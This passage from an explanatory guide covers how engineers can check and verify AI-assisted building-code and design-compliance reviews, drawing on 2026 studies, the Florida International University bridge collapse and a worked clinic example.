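This arrangement consistently gave the correct answer, 3,019 watts. Without COMcheck, language models gave answers that included 5,500, 7,585, 5,400 and 3,019 watts. Wan and colleagues traced the differences to the choice of table. Some models used values from an appendix for rating a building's overall performance instead of the ordinary design allowance. A bank with 5,000 watts of lighting would comply under three of those four answers, although it exceeds the correct allowance by about two-thirds.

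A single question can't establish an error rate, but it does show that once COMcheck has the right inputs, the result no longer depends on which table the language model picks. The inputs are now the weak point. If the model extracts a floor area of 5,000 square metres or classifies the bank as an office, COMcheck will correctly calculate an allowance for the wrong building. Wan and colleagues demonstrated extraction on a few items, such as a ceiling's area and a lighting schedule, but didn't measure how often it fails. A reviewer should therefore compare the floor area, building type and edition with the project documents, but doesn't need to check the arithmetic.

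Unit conversion causes a less obvious error. Wan and colleagues note that the standard's metric edition sets a threshold of 2,300 square metres, while the other edition sets it at 25,000 square feet, which is about 2,323 square metres. A building of 2,310 square metres is over the metric threshold, but their system would convert its area to about 24,865 square feet and place it under the threshold.

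COMcheck can check only the rules that somebody has programmed into it. For other rules, Wan and colleagues suggest that a language model could search and interpret the building code, but they consider this too unreliable for regulatory use at present. An engineer should treat such an interpretation as a draft and record it separately from COMcheck's results.

### A person validates the rule code once

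Programming every rule by hand is expensive, so Alnuzha and Bloch had a language model write the code. A designer types a requirement in ordinary words. If the system already holds a matching rule, it runs the stored program. Otherwise, the language model writes a new one. It gets up to three attempts to produce a program that compiles, meaning one the computer can translate into a form it can run. The designer then examines the results on a building model and decides whether to store the program. A stored program then runs without the language model and gives the same verdicts for the same input.

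Alnuzha and Bloch first tested whether the system could find stored rules. They worded requests for six rules in five ways each, and it chose the right rule all 30 times. They then asked for four new rules, five times each, using a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro:

| New rule | Correct programs out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Ratio of a beam's span to its depth | 5 |
| Minimum door width | 5 |
| Bathroom doors open outward | 3 |
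| Bathroom doors don't hit furniture or fixtures | 1 |

One of the six failed programs never compiled. The other five ran normally but gave wrong verdicts, so the designer got no warning. Newer models may do better on the spatial rules, but this kind of failure will remain possible, and a person will still have to look for it.

That person doesn't need to read code. Alnuzha and Bloch recommend putting deliberate violations into a test model and confirming that the program finds them. Their own test of bathroom doors shows why, because every bathroom door in the model opened outward, and a program that passed all doors without checking which way they opened would have counted as correct. They later ran the successful programs on a different model, where the results also matched a manual check, but a door that opens inward would still have been a better test.

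Validating a program once is enough only if later building models store their data in the same way. Fuchs and colleagues examined this with 16 rules and 12 building models. A language model, GLM-4.7, wrote a checking program for each rule while it had the correct answers for four models. A second group of four models provided general hints for improvement, and the last four served as the final test. Fuchs and colleagues scored the programs with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1:

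F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The average score was 0.55 on the first group, 0.54 on the second and 0.40 on the unseen models. The simplest rules, which mostly compare one property with a limit, fell from 0.96 on the second group to 0.38 on the unseen models. Three rules scored perfectly on the first group and the unseen models, including a rule that a door must be on the same floor as its wall. A program that checked for large rooms with fewer than two doors found only about 4 of 25 violations in the unseen models. It relied on links between rooms and doors that some files leave out.

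Fuchs and colleagues used Solibri's results as the correct answers, so part of the disagreement may reflect different readings of a rule. The slab example is harder to explain this way, because no reading of the rule depends on whether the label is in German. Validation therefore applies to a particular kind of file as well as a particular rule, much as tool qualification in aviation applies to a stated use. A firm should repeat the test with deliberate violations before relying on the stored programs for models from a new consultant or after a change of design software.

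### Testing the solver, the set-up and the result separately

In structural design, a correct code check can give a useless result if the calculation before it was wrong. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests three parts of the process separately.

In the first test, Luo and colleagues run the solver, the program that calculates forces and deflections, on ten standard problems covering beams, trusses and frames. Its results must be within 1 per cent of a known formula or within 2 to 3 per cent of a separate commercial program. The solver passed all ten, and it must pass again after any change to its code.

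Next, the system checks that the structural model set up by the language model has connection points, at least one support and correctly applied loads. It then draws the structure and asks the user to confirm the type, dimensions, supports and loads before the solver starts. This step can catch an error where the language model has used a beam's total length as the length of one span. The solver could not detect this error, because both lengths describe a possible beam.

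The last test compares the results with the limits in the design code, such as a maximum deflection of 1/250 of the span for a simply supported beam. The system lists the actual value, the limit and any excess. The language model uses that list to change the design, and the system repeats the analysis up to ten times.

Luo and colleagues tested the system on 44 cases, ten times each. The repair loop raised the share of designs that met the coded limits from 56.8 to 98.6 per cent. A single prompt to a language model also achieved 56.8 per cent, so the additional agents didn't help until the system returned the violations to them. About six of the 440 runs still ended in a violation, all for frames. In each case, the system reported the failure and left the decision to the engineer.

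The same program guided the repairs and judged the final designs. The 98.6 per cent is therefore the share of designs that satisfied the coded limits, and it can't reveal a missing or wrong limit. Luo and colleagues also replaced the user's confirmation with an automatic default during the experiment, so the results don't measure how often an engineer would notice a wrong support in the preview. An engineer who adopts this method should check that preview carefully, because the later tests don't check whether the structure the user confirmed is the right one.

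### What an Approval in Principle certifies

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, report that the China Classification Society gave Approval in Principle to a floating foundation that an agent system designed for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. A classification society sets technical standards for ships and offshore structures and reviews designs against them. The system's language model decides which step to run next, while conventional programs optimise the structure's shape and size and simulate it in wind and waves.

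The team submitted drawings and calculations covering stability, strength, motion and mooring. The society's experts raised three rounds of questions, the first on the basis of the design and its stability, the second on strength and fatigue, and the third on mooring and extreme conditions. The team refined the design during the review, so the approval applies to the refined version. According to Yu and colleagues, the approval confirms that the design meets the code requirements at the concept level and provides a technical basis for detailed design.

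Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the approval doesn't cover detailed design, inspection during fabrication or final type approval. Their system doesn't produce weld maps, inspection schedules or lifting plans. They also say that effects such as breaking waves ultimately need physical tests or simulations that take a great deal of computation. An engineer couldn't use the certificate to justify sealing construction drawings.

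The certificate does not approve the system that produced the design either. Yu and colleagues use the system's internal score to decide when a design is ready. They set the threshold at 85 out of 100, submitted one design that scored 91, and concluded from its approval that the threshold predicts professional regulatory judgment. Their evidence does not support that conclusion, because the society never saw a design that scored 60 or 80. Such a design might also have passed, in which case the threshold would be of very little use to an engineer. Steel use and unit cost also make up 55 per cent of the score, while fatigue life makes up 15 per cent.

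In a second comparison, Yu and colleagues scored 11 existing projects with their own method and again with published classification rules. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.717, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is moderately encouraging, but the same team did both sets of scoring and the sample was small. A useful test would have outside reviewers assess several designs from both sides of the threshold without knowing their scores.

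### Sending only low-confidence findings to people

Many systems can attach a confidence score to each finding, and a firm may be tempted to have people examine only those with low scores. This works only if the wrong findings are concentrated among the low scores. In the invented drawing set, 48 of the 1,000 findings are wrong. Suppose a person examines the 100 findings with the lowest confidence and corrects any errors:

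| Relation between confidence and error | Errors among the 100 examined | Errors left among the other 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 8 |
| None | About 5 | About 43 |

Even the strong relation could be misleading. If the 40 errors that the person finds include all 38 false alarms but only two of the 10 misses, the eight remaining errors are all misses. This is plausible because a system that overlooks an obstruction may still give its pass a high confidence score. An element that the system never lists has no score.

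The studies above give little reason to assume that a system checking compliance is less confident when it is wrong. Wan and colleagues propose that a system list missing or uncertain data for a person to supply, but they didn't test the idea. The five faulty programs in Alnuzha and Bloch's experiment ran with no sign of a fault. An answer can also be wrong even if the system repeats it every time. Luo and colleagues used settings that made the language model's first designs score identically on every repetition, yet 43.2 per cent of the designs without the repair loop broke a coded limit.

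Using a second language model to check the first offers limited protection. In the lighting example, larger models tended to choose the same wrong appendix, so two of them could produce the same wrong allowance. Schweidtmann and Demeyer argue that a reviewing agent built on the same model as the designing agent isn't truly independent, and that its output should count only as evidence for a human reviewer.

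Facts outside the language model are better reasons to refer a check to a person than the model's own confidence. Data may be missing, two documents may give different values, or a solver's results may show that the structure exceeds a limit. The six frame designs that Luo and colleagues' system couldn't repair went to the engineer for this kind of reason, however confident the model was. These triggers won't catch every error, but the engineer can explain and test each of them.

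A firm that still wants to use confidence scores should first test them on its own drawings. People would redo a random sample of the AI's checks, drawn from both high and low scores, without seeing the score or the AI's verdict. The firm would then compare the AI's error rates at high and low scores, separately for flags and passes, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. If high-confidence passes are wrong about as often as low-confidence ones, the score doesn't help the firm choose which passes to examine.

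## How much of a layout to review at one time

Every check by a language model or a person requires choosing a review unit, which is the part of the drawings examined at one time. A model may receive a close-up of one room, a whole sheet or a set of thirty sheets, and a person has to choose which sheets to lay side by side.

A small review unit keeps the lettering legible and makes omissions easy to see. A reviewer who receives one room with three doors expects three verdicts on door width and will notice if there are only two. But a small unit can separate facts that need to be checked together. For example, a wall control at 47 inches is acceptable on a bare wall but too high behind a deep counter. If the control appears only on the electrical sheet and the counter only on the architectural plan, neither sheet shows a violation by itself. Finding the violation requires an interface check,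 which uses evidence from more than one review unit.

A large unit would include both the control and the counter, but it can make both harder to read because AI services may shrink an image before the model processes it. The architectural sheets in Li and colleagues' test of large drawings had a median length of about 6,800 pixels. If a service shrank such a sheet to 1,700 pixels, a limit chosen here for illustration, lettering an eighth of an inch high would go from 25 pixels to about 6. Under the same limit, a crop (a cut-out from the sheet) that covered 60 per cent of the sheet's length would leave the lettering about 10 pixels high. In an exploratory trial, Li and colleagues found that higher image resolution generally improved accuracy.

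### Adding close-ups to the whole sheet

Li and colleagues also measured how much close-ups help. They gave four models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash) all the questions from that test in four ways, and ran every combination three times.

| Method | Usual model calls per answer | Mean score of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sheet only | 1 | 36.4% |
| Whole sheet plus four fixed, overlapping crops | 1 | 49.3% |
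| Locate one or two likely places, then reread them in close-up | 3 | 41.4% |
| Search several regions, then reread up to two of them | 3 | 49.7% |

The model received the four crops along with the whole sheet, so the 13-point gain doesn't show that a model could work from crops alone. It might well do worse with only crops, because errors about how objects relate to each other were the largest group in the same benchmark, and a crop hides some of those relations.

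The 0.4-point gap between the crops and the search is too small to matter, because the standard deviation between runs of the same model in the benchmark's main test ranged from 0.3 to 3.0 points. The better method also depended on the discipline. Searching did best on architectural drawings, at 53.5 per cent, while the fixed crops did best on mechanical and transportation drawings.

Locating a target first helped on architectural and transportation drawings, but it lowered the score on mechanical drawings from 44.1 to 36.5 per cent. The model may have sometimes picked the wrong place and then given the close-up too much weight. Mechanical drawings also often show one part in several views, so answering correctly may require looking at a place the model didn't select.

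For compliance checking, fixed crops have an advantage that the scores don't measure. They cover the whole sheet every time, so an engineer can show that the model received a close-up of each area. When the model chooses the regions, it may not look closely at some areas. It can search for a particular bolt when asked about one, but a missing exit sign leaves nothing on the drawing to find.

Li and colleagues didn't test any GPT-6 model, and newer models may need less help. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of seven models scored over 93 per cent on questions about civil engineering drawings, which ranged from single sheets to whole sets. Those questions were multiple-choice, so the score can't be compared directly with the ones above. A firm can test whether crops still help by asking its current model the same 50 or so questions about its own sheets,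 once with crops and once without.

### When one sheet is harder than a whole set

Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues (2026) found in *AEC-Bench* that a task on a single sheet is often no easier than one that runs across a drawing set. They took construction documents from public projects and planted errors in them, such as a note with the wrong label or a reference to a detail that doesn't exist. The benchmark has 196 tasks at three scopes: a single sheet, several sheets of one drawing set, and several kinds of project document.

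Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) worked on the tasks as agents, able to open pages, run programs and decide what to do next. Each model tried the tasks with standard tools and again with extra document-reading tools from Nomic, a software company. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit. The last column below gives the lowest and highest of the eight results for each task.

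| Scope | Task | Number | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sheet | Answer a technical question about a detail | 14 | 35.7–85.7 |
| One sheet | Decide whether a detail's title matches the drawing | 15 | 40.0–86.7 |
| One sheet | Decide whether a callout describes the element it points to | 14 | 0–42.9 |
| Several sheets | Find references that lead nowhere | 51 | 61.0–84.3 |
| Several sheets | Find every reference to a given detail | 24 | 56.4–89.2 |
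| Several sheets | Compare the sheet index with the title blocks | 14 | 71.4–97.6 |
| Several documents | Find the right file, sheet and detail | 12 | 66.7–100 |
| Several documents | Find conflicts between specifications and drawings | 16 | 26.0–71.8 |
| Several documents | Review submittals | 36 | 6.5–23.1 |

A callout is a note with a line leading to the element it describes. The models handled callouts far worse than cross-references, even though a callout sits on one sheet and cross-references span a whole set. Cross-references are easier because each is a short string, such as "4/T7.1.1" for detail 4 on sheet T7.1.1, and an agent can extract every such string from the file and look for the matching sheet. To check a callout, the agent has to follow a line across a crowded drawing and recognise what is at the end of it.

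Mankodiya and colleagues grouped the 14 callout tasks by what they required. The models scored 100 per cent on the two tasks where the error was evident from the text alone, but only 5 per cent on the ten that required them to trace the line. With so few tasks, neither percentage is precise, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

This is partly because, in 77 per cent of runs, the agents used a program that extracts the text from a PDF and discards its position on the page. The agents built on OpenAI models also turned pages into images in 96 per cent of runs, against 32 per cent for the Claude agents, but did no better on the visual tasks. Cutting a sheet into smaller pieces would therefore not be enough to make callouts safe to leave to these models, and a person still has to confirm them.

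Nomic's tools helped most when the agent first had to find the right material. Average scores rose by 32.2 points on questions about details, 20.8 on conflicts between specifications and drawings, and 18.75 on finding a file or sheet. The tools made little difference on callouts. The average score there fell by 3.6 points according to the paper's text, but rose from 25.0 to 28.6 according to its table. With 14 tasks and one attempt at each, each task accounts for about 7 points, so a 3.6-point change in either direction means little.

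This suggests that an engineer can improve an AI check by selecting the relevant sheets before the model starts. To check a possible conflict between a door specification and the drawings, the engineer should give the model the specification clause, the door schedule and the affected plan instead of the full project folder.

The models did worst on submittals, which are documents a contractor sends for approval before installing a product. The best score was 23.1. The agents flagged too many problems, many of them false alarms. Nomic's tools gave the agents better access to the text, but a reviewer also has to judge which departures from a specification are important. Professionals can disagree about that, so the answer key may account for part of the low score. Still, a firm that gives this task to a similar agent can expect to spend much of its time closing flags.

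Three of the paper's four authors work for Nomic, which has an interest in results that favour its tools. The fourth works for Aurecon, an engineering consultancy. Nomic's announcement, *AEC-Bench* (2026), gives the company's own agent scores of 70.6 on single sheets, 88.3 on several sheets and 62.0 on several documents, and ranks it first at all three scopes.

That ranking holds only because the comparison averages two models from each developer. In the paper's table, GPT-5.4 with standard tools beats Nomic's agent on the three tasks that involve several sheets, averaging 90.4 to the agent's 88.3. With Nomic's tools, it also beats the agent on the three tasks that involve several documents, averaging 63.6 to 62.0. The developers have since replaced all four models, and no scores for their successors seem to have been published yet. The contrast between textual and visual tasks is more likely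 to last than any of the scores.

### Omissions grew as documents were added

Selecting the right material also matters for plain text. In *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification*, Qiao and Dick (2026) checked whether the electronic parts of small devices, such as health monitors, would work together. They drew their evidence from datasheets, in which manufacturers state a component's voltages, power use and operating limits.

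When Qiao and Dick gave GPT-5.4 five complete datasheets, about 223,000 tokens (word fragments), it left out several properties needed for the checks, even though the written instructions listed them. The omissions became more frequent as they added datasheets. Qiao and Dick give no counts, so their observation doesn't establish a safe number of documents.

Their main experiment does have numbers. It covered seven designs and 34 datasheets with 1,210 pages in total, and compared three ways of organising the work:

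| Method | Checks evaluated correctly |
|---|---|
| All datasheets at once, with a general request to assess compatibility | 14.9% |
| All datasheets at once, with written criteria for each check | 62.7% |
| Written criteria, with the work divided by connection | 97.5% |

A check counted as correct only if the system used the right properties, followed the right procedure and reached the right conclusion, so a correct verdict based on the wrong voltage counted as an error. This is stricter than most benchmarks, and it suits engineering because a verdict that is right by accident may be wrong once the design changes.

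Written criteria brought the larger gain, about 48 points. Without them, the model checked a requirement in one run and ignored it in the next. In some of the remaining errors, the model combined values from genuine datasheets that applied under different conditions. In one case, it combined the current limit of a component's 5-volt pins with the voltage limits of its 3.3-volt pins.

The third method added 35 points. Qiao and Dick treated each connection as a separate unit, such as one power supply with the parts it feeds, or one data link with the devices on it. For each unit, the system retrieved only the properties named in the criteria. A language model then wrote a short program, and ordinary software did the arithmetic. The average request contained about 4,700 tokens.

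The smaller unit doesn't account for all of those 35 points, because the system also extracted and organised the datasheet values in advance. Qiao and Dick wrote the criteria themselves and established the correct answers by hand, so a test by outsiders might give a lower figure. The system can't read values from graphs, which rules out some common power components.

### Passing a result from one unit to the next

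Dividing the work by connection creates an obvious problem for power. A battery may feed a regulator that in turn feeds a sensor and a radio. The reviewer of the battery needs the total demand, but the sensor and the radio belong to another unit. Qiao and Dick solve this by passing a single number between units. For each device that supplies others, the system calculates:

input power = the device's own consumption + the sum of (each downstream demand ÷ the efficiency of the path to it)

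Suppose the regulator uses 0.1 watts itself and supplies 0.4 watts to the sensor and 1.2 watts to the radio at an efficiency of 80 per cent. Its input power is 0.1 + 1.6 ÷ 0.8 = 2.1 watts. The system starts at the far ends of the power network and works back towards the source, so the unit that contains the battery takes the 2.1-watt figure as an input and doesn't need the sensor's datasheet.

A building has many interface checks of this kind. The reviewer of each floor's electrical plan can total the demand on that floor and pass the figure to whoever checks the main panel. Similarly, the reviewer of an upper floor can pass its occupant count to the reviewer of the stair. Each figure should include its source and the drawing revision, because an error in it will affect every unit that receives it.

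This method works only for numerical relations. Checking a fan control above a deep counter depends on where the two are placed, so the person or model deciding the check needs both drawings.

### A bridge review that left out the joints

Human reviewers can also choose the wrong unit to review. In March 2018, a partly built pedestrian bridge at Florida International University fell onto a road in Miami and killed six people. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the span failed at a node, a joint where two members of its concrete truss met the deck. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the force on this joint and overestimated its strength. Construction Dive reported that the force was almost double what FIGG had calculated.

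Another firm, Louis Berger, had reviewed the design before construction. Its engineer built an independent computer model of the bridge and calculated the forces in the members. "My model was for the structure as one structure," the engineer told investigators. The review covered the completed bridge and didn't analyse the joints or the stages of construction.

Louis Berger had therefore reviewed the largest possible unit and still missed the error. A model of the whole bridge gave the force in each member, but somebody also had to check whether the joint could transfer that force to the deck. Leaving out the construction stages mattered too, because the joint first cracked when workers removed the temporary supports and the span carried its own weight for the first time. A model of the finished bridge doesn't represent that condition.

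The scope shrank for commercial reasons. Louis Berger first offered to do the review for $110,000 in 10 weeks, but accepted $61,000 and 7 weeks after two other firms submitted lower bids. The engineer said he had suggested analysing the joints, but the designer hadn't agreed to the time and budget for it. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody had revised the scope in the contract. Louis Berger nevertheless signed letters certifying that it had verified the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. Readers of those letters had no way to know that the review had left out the joints.

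Florida's manual called for a comprehensive, independent verification of such bridges but didn't specifically require checking every joint. The NTSB concluded that such a requirement might have prevented the collapse, and recommended that the state add one. It attributed the collapse mainly to FIGG's calculation errors and listed the inadequate review as a contributing cause. The narrow scope wasn't the review's only weakness, because Louis Berger also lacked the state's qualification for this type of work.

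If one reviewer takes the structural drawings and another the mechanical drawings, each can do careful work while nobody checks whether the ducts fit below the beams. Agreeing on a list of interface checks before the firm sets the fee makes those checks harder to drop unnoticed.

### Dividing the drawings without losing the relations

The evidence supports small units for reading and a separate review of the relations between them. An engineer can organise this in five steps.

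1. **List the relations that cross sheets.** Go through the rules before dividing anything, and write beside each one which sheets hold its evidence. Include conditions during construction if the design has to satisfy them.
2. **Divide by system or by room.** Put the boundaries where they cut the fewest relations, and keep each schedule with the plans it describes. Any relation that still crosses a boundary becomes an interface check.
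3. **Review each unit.** Give the model the whole sheet together with overlapping crops, and require a verdict for every check on the unit's list. For a human reviewer, the unit should also be small enough to finish without rushing.
4. **Review the interfaces.** Take each interface check in turn and put only its own evidence side by side.
5. **Review the whole set.** Check the matters that belong to no single unit, such as whether every sheet shows the same revision.

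The rules can determine how much neighbouring crops should overlap. Suppose the evidence for a check never spans more than a distance *d*, measured across the cut. If the crops overlap by at least *d*, all the evidence for each check falls within one crop or the other. Evidence that starts before the overlap fits within the first crop, and evidence that starts in the overlap or beyond it fits within the second.

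For the 67-inch wheelchair turning circle in the newer accessibility standard, the crops should therefore overlap by at least 67 inches of floor. On a plan at a quarter of an inch to the foot, that is about 1.4 inches of paper. Checking the distance from the furthest room to an exit requires the whole floor, because no reasonable overlap can cover that distance.

An element in the overlap between two crops may get two findings, one from each crop. If they agree, the reviewer merges them. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, so a person should check the element.

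### A 12-sheet layout

Suppose the invented drawing set with 1,000 checks is for a two-storey clinic and has 12 sheets. Sheet 1 has the index, code summary and general notes. Sheets 2 and 3 have the floor plans, sheet 4 shows sections and stairs, and sheet 5 has the door and room schedules. Sheets 6 and 7 show the structural framing, sheets 8 and 9 have the mechanical plans and equipment lists, sheets 10 and 11 have the electrical plans, and sheet 12 has the panel schedules.

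Twelve sheets form 66 possible pairs, and most pairs share nothing that needs checking. Working from the rules is quicker than comparing every pair. The engineer lists the evidence for each rule and then divides the set by system:

| Part of the review | Sheets | Added for context | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, doors and exits | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 460 |
| Structure | 6, 7 | 4 | 90 |
| Mechanical | 8, 9 | 2, 3 | 120 |
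| Electrical | 10, 11, 12 | 2, 3 | 200 |
| Interfaces | As each check requires | None | 115 |
| Whole set | 1 to 12 | None | 15 |

The context sheets help a reviewer identify rooms and levels. For example, the electrical reviewer needs the floor plan to know that a space is a treatment room, but doesn't check the width of its doors.

The division keeps the door schedule with the floor plans. If every sheet were a separate unit, each door's fire rating would need an interface check, since the door is on a plan and its rating is in the schedule. A clinic with 60 doors would need 60 more interface checks, and no drawing would be easier to read.

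Within a unit, the model still receives one sheet at a time with its crops, plus the door schedule when it checks doors. On sheet 2, the engineer might cut four crops around groups of rooms, with the necessary overlap. Crops that follow the walls are better than four equal quarters, which could split a bathroom.

The interface review then covers relations like these:

| Interface check | Evidence | Conflict |
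|---|---|---|
| Reach to a wall control | Counter on sheet 2, control on sheet 10 | The control is at 47 inches, but the counter lowers the limit to 46 |
| Ceiling height below a duct | Sheets 4, 6 and 8 | The beam, duct and ceiling don't fit in the storey height |
| Power for an air-handling unit | Equipment list on sheet 9, panel schedule on sheet 12 | The unit needs a 40-amp circuit, but the schedule provides 30 |
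| Opening for a duct through the upper floor | Sheets 6, 8 and 9 | The framing plan has the opening one bay away from the duct |

The ceiling height shows why each unit can pass its own review even when the whole design doesn't fit. The storey height on sheet 4 is 144 inches. The floor slab takes 6 inches and the beam on sheet 6 takes 24. The insulated duct on sheet 8 needs 18 inches below the beam, the ceiling construction needs 4, and the clinic requires a clear height of 96. These add up to 148 inches, so the design is 4 inches short. The structural and mechanical reviewers could still approve the beam and the duct, because they would normally check only that the beam is strong enough and the duct is large enough for its airflow.

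For each interface check, the reviewer should see matching areas of the relevant sheets side by side. These areas are easy to match because the disciplines share gridlines, which are lettered and numbered reference lines. For example, a crop of sheet 2 around gridlines B and 3 goes next to the same area of sheet 10, so the counter and the control appear together at a legible size. If the clinic has a building model, a rule engine can compare the geometry of the ducts and beams.

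The last 15 checks concern the whole set. Software can compare the sheet index with the title blocks and confirm that every reference leads to a detail that exists. The multi-sheet results in Mankodiya and colleagues suggest that a language model can help with this, although even the best results left errors. Somebody also has to confirm that the floor areas and occupant numbers in the code summary match the plans, because many other checks depend on them.

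The engineer should compare the number of verdicts with the number expected. The four units should return 870 verdicts. If they return 851, the engineer can use the list to identify the 19 checks without a verdict, which would otherwise look like passes. The count doesn't reveal wrong verdicts, and it depends on a complete list of elements, so the engineer should count the doors on the plans as well as in the schedule.

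At the five minutes per check assumed earlier, a person would need about 9.6 hours for the 115 interface checks and 83 hours for all 1,000. If the budget doesn't cover the 9.6 hours, the record should list the interface checks that nobody made, and the engineer should settle them before sealing the drawings. The list of interface checks is also useful when a sheet changes. If the structural engineer deepens a beam on sheet 6, the firm repeats the affected structural checks and every interface check that involves sheet 6, including the ceiling height below the duct.

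## How to verify a violation the AI reports

The engineer now has to sort the clinic's 78 flags into violations and false alarms. If the engineer forwards the whole list, designers will change details that already comply. If the engineer closes flags on a quick impression, some violations the AI found will stay in the design.

### The procedure for one flag

1. **Open the clause.** Read it in the edition the jurisdiction has adopted, together with any local amendments. Don't rely on the AI's quotation.
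2. **Confirm that the clause applies.** Compare its scope, conditions and exceptions with the type of building and the kind of work.
3. **Find the element on the current revision of the drawing.** Make sure the value in the finding belongs to that element and not to its neighbour.
4. **Measure or recompute.** Take the value from the drawing before looking at the AI's number.
5. **Decide.** The flag is a violation, a false alarm or undecided.
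6. **Record the reason.** Write enough for another engineer to repeat the decision.

Step 1 matters because a model can cite a clause that doesn't exist. The Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide for architects, describes a hypothetical code study in which a language model mixes the base code with another jurisdiction's amendment and cites a fire-resistance provision that isn't in the adopted edition. Nobody is assigned to trace the citation, so the architect seals the drawings without reading the provision.

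In step 4, an engineer who has already seen the AI's number may read it back off the drawing, a form of automation bias. *AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) gives an example of independent recomputation. A drawing shows a hole between 55.070 and 55.090 wide, a pin between 54.992 and 55.000, and a stated clearance of 0.070 to 0.098. The smallest hole minus the largest pin gives 0.070, and the largest hole minus the smallest pin gives 0.098, so the stated clearance matches the dimensions. When Chen and Cheng changed the stated maximum to 0.099, the same subtraction revealed the mismatch.

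Some flags have to stay undecided at step 5. Chen and Cheng show a parts list numbered 63, 62, 60 and 59. Item 61 may be missing by mistake, or somebody may have deleted the part on purpose. The checker can't tell which from the drawing without the revision history and the firm's numbering policy. Language models also have trouble telling a lack of evidence from a violation. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), a study of 109 open-source software projects, found this even in the strongest models, which were over 90 per cent accurate.

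### One flag that is right and one that is wrong

One of the AI's flags on the clinic drawings concerns a wall control. Sheet 10 shows the control 47 inches above the floor, and sheet 2 shows it behind a counter. The AI cites a 46-inch limit from section 308.3 of the 2010 ADA standards. The engineer opens the section and confirms that this is the limit above an obstruction more than 10 inches deep. The ADA standards are federal, so a local amendment can't relax them, but the engineer also checks the state's building code in case it is stricter. No other control in the room operates the same equipment, so the exemption for redundant controls doesn't apply.

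On the current sheets, the engineer reads a mounting height of 47 inches and a counter depth of 24 inches, and uses the gridlines to confirm that the control is behind the counter. The control is one inch too high, so the flag is correct.

The AI also flags a ceiling-fan control at 52 inches in the upstairs waiting room on sheet 11. The clause applies, and the control is above the 48-inch limit. But the AI used revision 2 of the sheet, and revision 3 adds a second control for the same fan at 44 inches. The engineer traces both controls to the fan, confirms that neither is a light switch, and closes the flag as a false alarm under the exemption for redundant controls. If the engineer had only repeated the AI's height comparison, they would have wrongly confirmed the violation.

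The record should state that the high control complies only because of the low one. Otherwise a designer could later remove the low control without realising that this creates a violation.

### What a finding must contain

The engineer can carry out these steps quickly only if the finding contains the following:

| Item | Example | What the engineer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clause and edition | 2010 ADA standards, section 308.3 | Reads the rule and its exceptions |
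| Sheet and location | Sheet 10, near gridlines B and 3 | Finds the element |
| Measured value | 47 inches | Compares it with an independent measurement |
| Limit | 46 inches, because of the counter | Sees which condition the AI applied |
| Drawing revision | Sheet 10, revision 4; sheet 2, revision 6 | Confirms that both sheets are current |

If the engineer's measurement differs from the AI's but still confirms the violation, the engineer should note the difference. The AI may have read the value from a different element, in which case its finding for that element may also be wrong.

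Chen and Cheng propose a longer list that includes the software version, the severity and the assumptions behind applying the clause. The assumptions are the most useful addition. If the report had listed "no other control for this fan" as an assumption, the engineer would have known to look for another control in the waiting room.

Commercial products may provide less. UpCodes (2026) describes its Plan Review feature as sorting issues by severity and category and linking them to a drawing page and a code section. The announcement doesn't mention a measured value, a limit or a drawing revision. A firm considering such a product should ask to see a real finding.

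A well-written explanation can't replace these items, because a language model can write equally confident text whether its verdict is right or wrong. For example, if a system swaps the heights of two neighbouring controls, its explanation can still quote the correct clause and compare both numbers correctly with the limit. Chen and Cheng write that "fluent output is not a formal derivation". In a derivation, a reader can trace every step to its source. Their proposed system would leave a finding undecided if its explanation lacked a drawing location, an authorised clause or a completed test. They haven't built the system, so nobody knows how many findings it would leave undecided.

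### What share of the flags are right

Of the 78 flags in the clinic example, 40 are right, or 51 per cent. This share (the precision) depends on how common violations are as well as on the quality of the AI. If *v* is the share of checks with a violation, then:

share of flags that are right = (recall × *v*) ÷ (recall × *v* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *v*))

In the example, recall is 80 per cent, and the AI wrongly flags 38 of the 950 compliant checks, a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent. With both rates held constant, the share changes as follows:

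| Violations in 1,000 checks | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 36 | 69% |
| 50 | 40 | 38 | 51% |
| 20 | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 5 | 4 | 40 | 9% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the checks in every row are compliant. A careful design team will therefore find the same tool more annoying than a careless team will. At five minutes per flag, the engineer spends about 10 minutes per confirmed violation when there are 50 violations, and about 30 minutes when there are 10.

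Even when only 17 per cent of flags are correct, they are worth verifying, because a flagged check is about 17 times as likely to contain a violation as one picked at random. Flags from real systems may improve on random selection by much less. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tested software that looks for factual errors in reviews of scientific papers, where 4.8 per cent of the comments contained one. Among the 5 per cent of comments that the software rated most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random selection, so about 10 to 14 per cent of those flags were right. Reviews of papers are very different from engineering drawings, but violations in a competent design may be about as rare as the errors in those reviews.

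### Figures from real projects

No 2026 study seems to report both precision and recall for code checking on real building projects. The nearest evidence comes from Seattle's test of CivCheck, an AI tool for checking permit applications. According to the City of Seattle (2026), the vendor ran real applications through the tool from March to October 2025. City staff reviewed the same applications, and the city then compared the results. CivCheck was 87 per cent accurate on whether applications were complete and 92 per cent accurate on whether designs complied.

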